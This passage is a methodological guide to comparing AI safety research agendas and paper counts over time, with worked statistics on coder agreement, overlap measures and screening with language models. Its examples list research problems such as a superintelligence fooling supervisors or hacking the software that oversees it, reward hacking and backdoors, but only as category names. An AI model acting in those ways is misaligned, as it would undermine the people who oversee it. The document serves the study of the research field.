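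| Problem on the older list | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralize in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Corrigibility is unnatural for an agent with goals | 6 |
| Decisive actions against catastrophe may need plans too complex to understand | 0 |

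Fragile values has four times as many agendas as corrigibility, but this may not reflect how much attention each gets. The fragile values category is much broader, since it includes reward hacking, and an agenda with two people counts the same as one with a hundred. The zero is also hard to interpret, because the compilers say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". It could mean that nobody works on the problem or that the work does not lead to publications.

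The table also has no row for work that fits none of the 13 problems. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has a general entry for evaluations, which test what models can do and how they tend to behave. The entry's field for orthodox problems reads "none; a barometer for risk", and the review estimates that more than 100 full-time workers were doing evaluations. Someone who used only the older list to describe the field in 2024 would have missed one of its largest activities.

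Silva's study shows the opposite effect. It sorts papers from 2020 to 2025 into 19 areas of safety research adapted from two agendas published in 2025. Safe exploration, one of the five problems of 2016, is not among the 19. Some related work, such as conservative reinforcement learning (training that discourages a system from actions it has little data on), was classified as general machine learning. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list, by contrast, unsafe exploration is a category with 138 uses. Silva therefore found few safety papers for 2020 partly because the study used a definition from 2025.

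When the list of problems changes between periods, the remedy is to code the early problems against the late list and the late problems against the early list, recording what does not fit each time. The same remedy applies when a survey changes its categories between editions. Suppose 4 of 5 early problems have a place on the late list, but only 6 of 18 late problems have a place on the early one. Then most of the early problems have survived, and most of the late list is new. Coding in only one direction would show only one of these results.

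Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a similar method to compare two fields instead of two periods. They coded each paper first with its own field's categories and then with the combined list. Even among papers that barely engage with the other field, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the other field's list. Coding each field only with its own categories would have hidden that overlap.

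### Piloting the codebook and hiding the dates

Before the real coding starts, two people should try the draft codebook on a few documents from each period. For each disagreement, they should work out whether one of them misread the passage or the rules did not settle the case. Only the second kind of disagreement is a reason to change the rules. They should then freeze the codebook and start again on documents they have not discussed, because they will agree on the pilot documents partly from memory.

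Navaie has preregistered a protocol of this kind, filing the plan in a public registry in advance. Two coders will check a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas of research for five features, including worst-case testing and independent verification, and Navaie will report how well they agree. So far only a pilot of ten papers is available, which Navaie coded alone. None of the ten had independent verification, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8% for the share of papers that have it. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for coding mistakes.

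The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79, which is fairly high agreement, but it comes from a different exercise, in which a second coder scored three papers on eight principles, giving 24 scores to compare. Readers who see only the abstract could easily take the figure as evidence that the preregistered coding is reliable. Navaie also plans to include the pilot's codes in the full sample, which will work only if the rules stay the same.

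In a comparison over time, the coders should not know when a document appeared. A coder who expects language models to have changed the field is more likely to see a recent problem as new. Someone other than the coders can prepare the passages by removing dates, authors, references and product names. The coders should record the failure mode and guess the period from the edited passage, then fill in the system and method from the original. If their guesses are nearly always right, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report that.

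A document's reputation can influence coders too, because those who remember what a paper led to may credit it with proposals it never made. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, classified 191 papers submitted to the two conferences by the kind of claim each made. For comparison, they applied the same definitions to the texts of famous papers that had changed what researchers work on, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. None of the famous papers counted as mainly proposing a new direction.

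Coders should calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two fields, then scored 272 papers themselves. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. This review may have improved the final scores, but the first two kappas are a better measure of how well the definitions work, because they were calculated before Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had seen the model's answers.

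### Calculating agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two coders agree. But coders who both use the same category most of the time will often agree even if they barely read the documents. Three common statistics correct for this, each estimating the agreement expected by chance in a different way.

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of items that the first and second coders put in category *k*. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

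Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance:

*p*ₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (*q* − 1)

where πₖ is the average of *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ, and *q* is the number of categories.

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, with *D*ₑ = 1 − Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For two coders and unordered categories, *D*ₒ is the share of items on which they disagree. The total number of labels is *n*, so 100 items with two coders give 200, and *n*ₖ is the number in category *k*. Alpha is useful when there are more than two coders or when some coders skipped items.

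In both invented cases below, the coders decide whether each of 100 problems has an ancestor in an earlier agenda, and they agree on 85.

| | Most problems have an ancestor | About half have an ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 80 | 43 |
| Only the first says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Both say no | 5 | 42 |
| Agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
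| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the first case, one coder says yes to 88 problems and the other to 87. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812, so κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31. For AC1, the average share of yes answers is 0.875, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.2188 and AC1 = (0.85 − 0.2188) / (1 − 0.2188) = 0.81. In the second case, chance agreement is about 0.50 under both methods, so they give the same result.

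The gap in the first case comes from different assumptions about guessing. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if the two coders said yes at random 88% and 87% of the time, in which case they would agree on most items. AC1 assumes that coders guess only on some items, and that a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. When most answers are the same, it assumes that guessing was rare.

Both figures are correct, but they can lead readers to opposite conclusions about the same coders, so it helps to look at the rare category directly. At least one coder answered "no" for 20 problems, but both did for only 5 of them. The coders therefore can't reliably identify new problems, which matters if the study is about how many problems are new. In that case, kappa is the better guide, and reporting only the AC1 of 0.81 would be falsely reassuring. The coding is good enough if the study only needs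 to show that most problems have an ancestor. Researchers should publish the four cell counts so that readers can judge for themselves.

They should also give a margin of error. A rough standard error for kappa is √[*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ)/*N*] / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *N* is the number of items. Even with 100 items, this gives a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.63 in the first case and 0.56 to 0.84 in the second. Navaie's 24 scores would leave more uncertainty, especially since they come from only three papers.

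When categories have an order, a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. Navaie's scores run from 0 to 2, and the reported kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Most codes for problems have no order, so unweighted kappa is the right choice.

Researchers should calculate agreement for each period as well as overall. If coders agree well on recent agendas but poorly on old ones, some of the apparent change between the periods may come from errors in coding the older documents.

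### Language models as coders

Few teams can read tens of thousands of papers, so large studies increasingly use language models as coders. Silva's study is a useful example because it reports several checks. One model sorted every paper by title and abstract, and a related model did more detailed coding of the 8,374 that passed this first screen. Silva then had a model from a different family repeat both stages on samples, using the same instructions. Silva oversampled the rarer categories, so most of the agreement figures are weighted to reflect the full set of papers.

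| Decision | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop the paper at the first screen | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Whether safety or ethics is at least an equal goal of the paper | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Whether the abstract mentions harm to people or groups | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Which group of research areas the paper belongs to | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The last three rows have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. About 77% of the screened papers passed the test in the second row, so the models would often have agreed by chance. In the last row they had 14 groups to choose from, which makes chance agreement much less likely. However, both models were given the paper's classification as safety or ethics, which ruled out half of the groups. The 0.83 probably overstates how well they would agree without that information.

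One of the study's authors then reviewed 131 disagreements between the models, working from titles and abstracts, and sided with the study's original labels in 96 of them (73%). The reviewer supported the original label in 29 of 34 disagreements about whether safety or ethics was at least an equal goal, but in only 12 of 30 at the first screen. In the other 18, the original model had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped. Silva had designed the screen to err toward keeping papers, because the second stage could still remove any that didn't belong.

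The reviewer saw only cases on which the models disagreed, so the 73% is not the accuracy of the coding. Silva acknowledges that no one checked papers on which both models made the same mistake. The first screen dropped 60,916 papers, and if 1% of them were dropped through mistakes that both models would make, the study would be missing about 600 papers. Such mistakes are plausible, since both models read the same abstracts and follow the same instructions. For instance, Silva's reviewer found that the original labels missed abstracts that only implied a Black community, with phrases such as "dark-skinned patients", and a second model could easily miss them too.

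To find errors that the models share, people have to check a random sample of all the papers, including those on which the models agree. If they check 100 papers on which the models agree and find 4 mistakes, the 95% interval for the error rate among such papers is roughly 2% to 10%. Ideally, two people who have not seen the models' answers should label the sample, so the study can also report how well they agree with each other.

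Yang and colleagues show why the second coder should not see the first one's answers. They ran one model three times on each paper and took the majority label, then had a second model audit the results. The two models agreed on the type of claim in 85% of cases, which Yang and colleagues treat as a likely upper limit because the second model had seen the first one's output. A person who had seen neither model's answers agreed with the first model in 81% of cases. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, which is more likely here because about three-quarters of the papers fell into one category. If the person used the categories about as often as the model did, kappa would be only about 0.53.

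Agreement between models also doesn't show that their shared definition is right for the question. Silva's two models agreed almost perfectly on the first screen because they followed the same definition. Silva compared this screen with Roytburg and Miller's earlier classification, using papers that appear in both studies. Of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, Silva's model put 81% in the same class. Of the 1,882 they had classed as safety, it put only 27% there and most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning, mainly because Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety.

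A language model used to compare old and new agendas has probably seen the famous ones in training, along with years of commentary on them, so it may recognize them even with the dates removed. People can code a few dozen agendas themselves, and a model is more useful afterwards, for finding passages they may have missed.

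## Measuring how much two coded lists differ

Once coders have agreed on their rules, they record which problems in an early list match which problems in a late one, in a table called a crosswalk. Every measure of overlap starts from the crosswalk, so one wrong match affects all of them.

### Recording the matches

Each row links one early problem to one late problem, cites the passages that support the match, and marks the match as clear or disputable. Six relations cover nearly every case.

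| Relation | How it looks in the crosswalk |
|---|---|
| One-to-one match | An early and a late problem share a row and appear nowhere else |
| Renaming | The same, with a note that the names differ |
| Split | One early problem has several rows, each with a different late problem |
| Merge | Several early problems have rows with the same late problem |
| Entry | A late problem has a blank in the early column |
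| Exit | An early problem has a blank in the late column |

Coders can get the same count from both lists, despite splits and merges, by treating all problems that are linked to each other as a single group. If an early problem splits into three late ones, the four entries form one shared group. However, a very broad late problem can pull several separate early ones into one group, which makes the lists seem to share less than they do.

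### Measures of overlap

Let *s* be the number of groups on both lists, *e* the number only on the early list, and *l* the number only on the late list. The Jaccard index is *s* / (*s* + *e* + *l*), the share of groups on at least one list that are on both.

The overlap coefficient, *s* / (*s* + min(*e*, *l*)), is the share of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one. If all five problems on an early list also appear on a later list of 20, the Jaccard index is only 0.25, but the overlap coefficient is 1. The coefficient suits lists of unequal length, though a very short list can score 1 against almost any survey.

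Neither measure has a direction, so swapping the two lists gives the same result. Claims about change usually do have a direction, and two simple rates fit them better:

persistence = early problems with a match / all early problems

entry rate = late problems without a match / all late problems

In the same example, persistence is 100% and the entry rate is 75%. Both rates count individual problems, so they don't require any grouping.

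Where both lists state priorities, a rank correlation shows whether they put the shared problems in a similar order. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of shared problems and *d* is the difference between a problem's two ranks. Suppose five problems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the early list and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 in the late one. Then Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. That looks like strong agreement, but 8 of the 120 possible orders would do at least as well, so it could easily be chance. The measure also ignores entries and exits.

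The formula assumes that no two problems are tied, but published priorities often contain ties. Hendrycks later helped write a forum post that repeats much of the 2021 list for readers worried about existential risk and rates each area from one to three dots. All seven areas in its alignment and systemic safety sections get three dots for neglectedness, and five of them get three for importance, which leaves almost no ranking to correlate.

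### Comparing shares of attention

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) applies when each topic carries a weight, such as its share of the pages. It measures how far apart two distributions of attention are. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same topics, with *M* as their average,

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

A topic with no weight in one list contributes zero to that list's sum. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no topic in common.

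Suppose three topics have shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the early list and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the late list. The average is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). The first sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.257 + 0 − 0.161 = 0.096. The second sum has the same terms in reverse order, so the divergence is also 0.096 bits.

This is under a tenth of the maximum, although 30% of all attention has moved from one topic to another. Readers will understand the 30% more easily, so it should appear next to the divergence. The two measures can also rank changes differently. Moving from (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) also shifts 30%, but the divergence is higher, at 0.18 bits, because the third topic started at zero.

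SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default. It gives 0.26 for the first example, which someone could mistake for a much larger difference than 0.096.

### Choosing the weights

Researchers can weight all problems equally, weight each problem by the space it gets, or use the authors' priorities. In the three-topic example, if both lists name one problem under each topic, equal weights make the distributions identical and the divergence is 0. The divergence of 0.096 then comes entirely from some other weighting, such as page count.

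The choice matters for real documents too. Here are the weights of two of the 18 challenges that Anwar and colleagues named in 2024.

| Weight | LLM agents | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 of 18 (6%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Pages | about 4 of 98 (4%) | about 13 of 98 (13%) |
| Research questions | 6 of 214 (3%) | 34 of 214 (16%) |

Governance gets the same attention as agents by the first measure and more than five times as much by the last. This doesn't show that the authors thought governance was five times as important, since they may have needed more room to cover it or may have divided it more finely.

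Another problem with page counts is that they can reflect how much other people had already written about a topic. Amodei and colleagues say they reviewed earlier work at length for safe exploration and distributional shift (conditions in use that differ from those in training) because a sizable literature existed. For side effects and reward hacking, where there was less, they mainly tried to define the problem.

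Stated priorities come closest to what most readers mean by attention, but authors rarely give them as a single number. The forum post gives defending computer networks with machine learning two dots for importance, three for neglectedness and three for tractability. Among the same seven areas, it gets 11% of the weight if only importance counts and 18% if the three ratings are multiplied. Equal weights are the safest default, as long as the lists have a similar level of detail. Researchers who use other weights should choose them before seeing the results and also report the equal-weight figure.

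### The difference within a period

Any difference between lists from different periods has to be compared with the difference between lists from the same period, since authors writing at the same time also have different interests and readers.

The forum post and the 2021 paper differ considerably, even though they have the same lead author and were written close together. The paper has a section on proxy gaming, its name for reward hacking. The post moves it to a list of possible additional areas and calls it "not clearly an area in its own right", because it is currently a mixture of other problems. Power-seeking gets only a clause in the paper but is a main area in the post. A coder who knew only the dates might report that reward hacking had left the field and power-seeking had entered it. But Hendrycks and the post's other contributors say they wrote it because much of the paper's academic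 audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

Authors writing in the same year can also divide the field differently. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the four headings of the 2021 list (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) as approaches to one of its ten problems. Anwar and colleagues, who published their list within a few months of it, used none of the four as a heading.

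### Shuffling the dates

With several agendas from each period, a permutation test can check whether the gap between periods is larger than chance would produce:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of agendas, for example as 1 minus the Jaccard index.
2. Take the average distance between agendas from different periods and subtract the average distance between agendas from the same period. Call the result *T*.
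3. Shuffle the labels "early" and "late" among the agendas, keeping the same number of each, and recalculate *T*.
4. Repeat this for every possible arrangement, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
5. The *p*-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, in which *T* is at least as large as it really was.

If the dates make no difference, the real arrangement should look like any other. Suppose three early and three late agendas differ by 0.78 on average across periods and by 0.62 within them, so that *T* = 0.16. There are 20 ways to choose which three are early, but swapping the two labels leaves *T* unchanged, so only 10 arrangements are distinct. The smallest possible *p* is therefore 1/10, when the real arrangement has the largest *T*, so no result from six agendas could reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

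With four agendas in each period there are 35 different arrangements, and the true one must rank first to get *p* below 0.05, because ranking second gives 2/35 = 0.057. Five agendas in each period give 126 arrangements. With so few documents, a real but moderate change will often miss the threshold, so a high *p*-value is not evidence that nothing changed. The study should report *T* itself and the smallest *p*-value the test could have produced.

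Roytburg and Miller used this method to test whether safety and ethics researchers work separately. They kept the network of co-authors fixed, shuffled the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times and recalculated the share of collaborations between researchers in the same camp. The real share was 83.1%, and *p* was far below 0.01. Their network had 4,564 authors, far more data than a study of agendas would have, since it may cover only eight or ten documents.

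The number of independent documents may be smaller still. If one agenda is a synthesis of another, the two will be similar whatever their dates, so the shuffle should treat them as one unit. If the sample includes both surveys and manifestos, researchers should shuffle dates only within each type.

### A worked comparison of the 2016, 2021 and 2024 lists

The comparison below shows how the calculations work on real documents and is not a finding about the field. One coder who knew the dates did the coding, and no second coder checked the matches.

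The 2016 list has five problems. The 2021 list has 14 if the coder follows its numbered subsections and splits three that each contain two separable problems, such as calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and honesty. The 2024 list has 18 challenges, and a match with part of a challenge counts as a match with the whole.

| 2016 problem | 2021 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
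| Side effects | Unintended consequences (renamed) | LLM agents (merged) |
| Reward hacking | Proxy gaming (renamed) | LLM agents (merged) |
| Scalable oversight | No match (disputable) | Evaluation |
| Safe exploration | No match (disputable) | No match (disputable) |
| Distributional shift | Tail risks, anomaly detection and calibration (split) | Finetuning (disputable) |
| *No 2016 match* | *9 of 14 problems* | *15 of 18 challenges* |

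Hendrycks and colleagues split distributional shift in 2021 because Amodei and colleagues had asked that a system in unfamiliar conditions often perform well and that it detect when it is performing badly. They put the first requirement under robustness to rare events. The second became anomaly detection and calibration, which they put under monitoring.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the same two lists by their headings. It places the 2016 problems mainly under alignment and robustness, and treats monitoring as one of the 2021 list's additions. The crosswalk broadly supports this, but shows that two of the five monitoring problems had a precedent in 2016.

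Four of the decisions are disputable:

- **Scalable oversight, 2021.** It has no section of its own. But under proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest systems that verify statements people can't check in a reasonable time.
- **Safe exploration, 2021.** The section on unintended consequences recommends agents that act cautiously, obey constraints and prefer reversible actions. In 2016, constraints and reversibility were among the proposed ways to explore safely. The 2021 advice isn't specifically about learning by trial and error, though.
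- **Safe exploration, 2024.** Anwar and colleagues ask how to make LLM agents more conservative when they are uncertain, and discuss testing them in a sandbox. Again, the concern is mostly with how agents act in use and not with how they explore while learning.
- **Distributional shift, 2024.** The challenge on finetuning, the further training that developers use to make a model safe, includes cases in which training mostly in English fails to carry over to languages with little data. This is a shift between training and use, but the challenge covers only one stage of training.

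Scalable oversight counts as a clear match in 2024, although its meaning has widened. In 2016 the difficulty was time, since a user could judge the result but needed a few hours to do so. In 2024 the topic also includes tasks that people may be unable to judge at all.

The next table gives the measures for this coding and for the same coding with every disputable decision reversed. The reversals that add matches pair scalable oversight with proxy gaming, and safe exploration with unintended consequences in 2021 and with LLM agents in 2024.

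| Measure | 2021 | 2021, reversed | 2024 | 2024, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3/5 (60%) | 5/5 (100%) | 4/5 (80%) | 4/5 (80%) |
| Entry rate | 9/14 (64%) | 9/14 (64%) | 15/18 (83%) | 16/18 (89%) |
| Jaccard index | 3/14 (0.21) | 3/12 (0.25) | 3/19 (0.16) | 2/19 (0.11) |
| Overlap coefficient | 3/5 (0.60) | 3/3 (1.00) | 3/4 (0.75) | 2/3 (0.67) |

Persistence is 80% in both 2024 columns only because one reversal adds a match and the other removes one. It is 100% if both disputable cases count as matches and 60% if neither does. The range for 2021 is the same, so the comparison can't show whether the 2016 problems were better represented in 2021 or in 2024.

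The high entry rate for 2024 is more reliable because it hardly depends on the disputed cases. It is partly due to scope, since the 2016 list left out social and economic effects. But of the 13 challenges that Anwar and colleagues describe as fully technical, 10 (77%) still have no match in the 2016 list. Dividing topics more finely also raises the rate. Four of the 18 challenges concern what models can do and how they do it, and a coarser list might have combined them into one.

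A rank correlation is impossible here because the 2016 list has no stated ranking. The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs topics that fit both lists, and the four headings of the 2021 list are suitable for comparing the first two lists. If all items have equal weight, and distributional shift is coded under robustness and the other 2016 problems under alignment, the 2016 list is 20% robustness, 0% monitoring, 80% alignment and 0% systemic safety. The 2021 list is 14%, 36%, 36% and 14%, which gives a divergence of 0.32 bits. Moving safe exploration to robustness leaves the divergence at 0.32. Instead dividing distributional shift equally among its three matches, two of which are under monitoring, lowers it to 0.18, so the treatment of that one problem accounts for almost half of the apparent difference.

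Three lists are too few for a permutation test, because there are only three ways to pick the odd one out and *p* can't be lower than 1/3. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small simulated environments for testing learning agents, provides a rough baseline. Its problems include side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration, so at least four of the five 2016 problems (80%) persisted after a year. Persistence in 2024 was also 80%, no lower than this minimum. But the baseline is probably too high, because the 2017 paper cites the 2016 one for its definition of side effects and both concentrate on reinforcement learning.

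Safe exploration is the only one of the five with no match in either later list, and even its absence may be due to scope. Anwar and colleagues deliberately left out robots and other embodied systems that learn, and asked other researchers to catalog those systems' problems.

The crosswalk can also test their claim that earlier collections missed many of these challenges. Using the same thresholds as before, the claim is supported if 12 or more of the 18 challenges have no ancestor, and refuted if fewer than 6 have none. Against the 2016 list alone, 15 have no ancestor, which supports the claim. But they also named the 2021 list among the earlier collections, and it contains many more ancestors. For example, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) descend from adversarial robustness, and the 2021 list already had a section on backdoors.

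With both lists, nine challenges have a clear ancestor and two, interpretability and trustworthiness, have a doubtful one. The other seven have none: in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), reasoning, multi-agent safety, trade-offs between safety and performance, pretraining, socioeconomic effects and governance. Between seven and nine challenges therefore lack an ancestor, so the claim remains undecided.

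Several of those seven problems did not originate with language models either. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment but covered only technical research. Anwar and colleagues cite another of the earlier collections on multi-agent safety and describe trade-offs between safety and performance as a long-standing problem in vision models. The strongest candidates for new problems are in-context learning, reasoning and pretraining, which all concern how language models learn and work.

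## Counting papers by topic

Agendas record what researchers recommend, but counting papers by topic can show what they work on. This takes five steps: choose a corpus, decide which papers concern alignment or safety, sort those papers into topics, divide each topic's count by a suitable total, and estimate the uncertainty. Two recent studies did this for largely the same conferences. Their results agree on how fast safety research has grown but differ on which topic was largest in the early years.

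### Choosing the corpus

The simplest corpus to define is every paper that a fixed set of conferences accepted. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. Silva used the same three conferences for 2020 to 2025 and added seven others: AAAI (a general AI conference), three on language processing and three on ethics.

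Conference programs give an exact total to divide by, and every paper in them has passed peer review. But they leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. The Tracker therefore presents its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, rather than a picture of the whole safety field.

Preprints appear sooner and include more of this work. arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, is too large to sort by hand, but *The Guardrail*, a free website, uses a language model to tag new arXiv papers every day. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out, partly because many authors post a paper there while a conference is considering it, so the same work could count twice. A study that uses both arXiv and conference papers can match titles and keep one copy of each paper, dated by its first appearance.

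Citations are another way to build a corpus. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and added about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety. This method is good for finding papers to read but poor for measuring change, because the resulting corpus favors the topics of the starting papers and, as its compiler acknowledges, recent years. It also includes no count of other machine learning papers, so it can't show whether safety's share of the field has grown.

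### Deciding what counts as safety

Some definitions depend on what the research is for. *How we define AI safety tools*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts research on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which includes a lot of ordinary reliability work.

Other criteria for including a paper depend on why people did the research. In a discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of papers on the safety of transformative AI, one of the compilers called some papers by Hendrycks very borderline. The compiler thought this research would have happened even if nobody had been motivated by the safety of transformative AI. This test makes sense for a list of the safety community's contributions, but it is hard to apply consistently because abstracts rarely show whether the research would have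 happened anyway.

Silva's comparison with Roytburg and Miller's dataset shows how much the definition of safety matters. In that dataset, 5,446 papers came from conferences that both studies covered, and Silva matched 4,317 of them. The table shows how Silva's first screen classified the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety.

| Class in Silva's screen | Share of the 1,882 papers | Approximate number |
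|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |

In their instructions to their language model, Roytburg and Miller define safety as making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved. Silva limits safety to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and puts most robustness work in the reliability class. Readers who prefer the broader definition can add that class back, but this raises the match only to 58%.

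Most of the remaining papers are classed as general machine learning because, according to Silva, they use safety vocabulary in another sense. Researchers who count safe exploration as a safety problem might still want to include some of them, such as those on conservative reinforcement learning.

The two classifications agree on more than 95% of papers at two ethics conferences but on only 37% at NeurIPS. The definition therefore matters most at the conferences that publish most of the technical work. A study's figure for any single year means little without its definition. Studies that code borderline areas such as reliability separately, as Silva does, let readers recalculate the totals with or without them.

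### Keyword search and language models

Keyword search takes little effort, and anyone who repeats it on the same texts gets the same result. Its main weakness is that words can have several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be social or statistical.

Roytburg and Miller tested their list of 114 safety keywords on papers they had labeled by hand. It caught 91% of the safety papers but also wrongly accepted 41% of the others. For their ethics keywords, the figures were 80% and 56%. The 91% is probably too high for the full corpus, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The 41% must be far too high for ordinary papers, since the safety and ethics keywords together matched only 13% of all NeurIPS papers.

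A search term can also determine which topic comes out largest. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for papers that contained an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383. The largest of their eight types of risk was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as classifiers that perform badly when some training labels are wrong. The smallest was undesirable behavior, which includes work on corrigibility. This ranking is not surprising, because the search terms included "robust" and their definition of safety covers everyday reliability.

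Keyword searches can also distort comparisons over time because vocabulary changes. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety terms, which include "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", from recent surveys. An older paper about tricking a model with a malicious input would probably use neither term. A list based on recent writing will therefore miss more old papers than new ones and exaggerate growth. Researchers can reduce this bias by taking terms from surveys in each period and checking how many known papers from each period the list finds.

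A language model can use context to tell these meanings apart and recognize an old problem under an old name. But its answers are harder to reproduce. Silva ran the models at a setting that lets their answers vary between runs, so repeating the study would not give exactly the same labels. Researchers should save every label along with the prompt and the exact model version. They also have to check the labels by hand, as with any coder.

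### Screening in two stages

Large studies often screen papers twice. The first pass removes only papers that are clearly irrelevant, and a stricter second pass examines the rest. Roytburg and Miller first filtered papers by keyword, which left 11,831, and then used a language model to remove almost half of those.

Silva screened the papers in two passes, both using language models. The first pass erred toward keeping papers and left 3,172 candidates for safety research. For the second, Silva used a much longer prompt, with worked examples of borderline cases, to judge how central safety was to each paper, and dropped those in which it was only a side note. About 69% of the candidates remained. Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the first screen cut the cost by about 81%.

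The second pass can't fix every mistake the first pass makes. It can't recover a paper that the first pass dropped. In Silva's design, it also can't reclassify a safety paper that the first pass filed under ethics; it can only record a disagreement.

Screening twice matters most when safety papers are rare. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers from an early year, 50 of them about safety, and 10,000 from a late year, 500 of them about safety. The wide pass keeps 96% of the safety papers and 10% of the others. Of the papers that remain, the strict pass keeps 90% of those about safety and 4% of the others.

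| | Early year | Late year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of safety papers | 50 | 500 | 10-fold |
| Counted with the strict pass alone | 443 | 830 | 1.9-fold |
| Counted with both passes | 83 | 470 | 5.7-fold |

With the strict pass alone, 398 of the 443 papers counted in the early year are mistakes. Two passes reduce this to about 40 of 83, which is still almost half, and the count still understates growth. The table treats the two passes' mistakes as unrelated, but both passes will often misclassify the same abstracts, so the real improvement would be smaller than the table shows.

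If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the share:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the proportion of safety papers that the whole procedure keeps, and *f* is the proportion of other papers it keeps. In the example, *t* = 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 and *f* = 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. The measured share for the late year is 4.7%, so the true share is (0.047 − 0.004) / 0.86 = 5%. For the early year, the measured share is 0.83%, and the same formula gives a true share of 0.5%.

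People can estimate these rates from the random samples they check, but the sample of dropped papers has to be large. In the late year, 68 of the 9,530 dropped papers are about safety, so a sample of 500 would contain only three or four safety papers.

Even a tiny error rate can distort the counts for early years. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020. If the procedure had wrongly kept one in every 1,000 of that year's other papers, about seven of the 34 would be mistakes.

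### Two counts of overlapping conferences

The Tracker used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts, and counted 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research. Silva's 2,182 safety papers are 3.1% of a corpus that covers more conferences but fewer years.

| Year | Safety papers in the Tracker | Safety papers in Silva's study |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | not covered |
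| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 of 9,672 (0.8%) | 126 of 16,935 (0.7%) |
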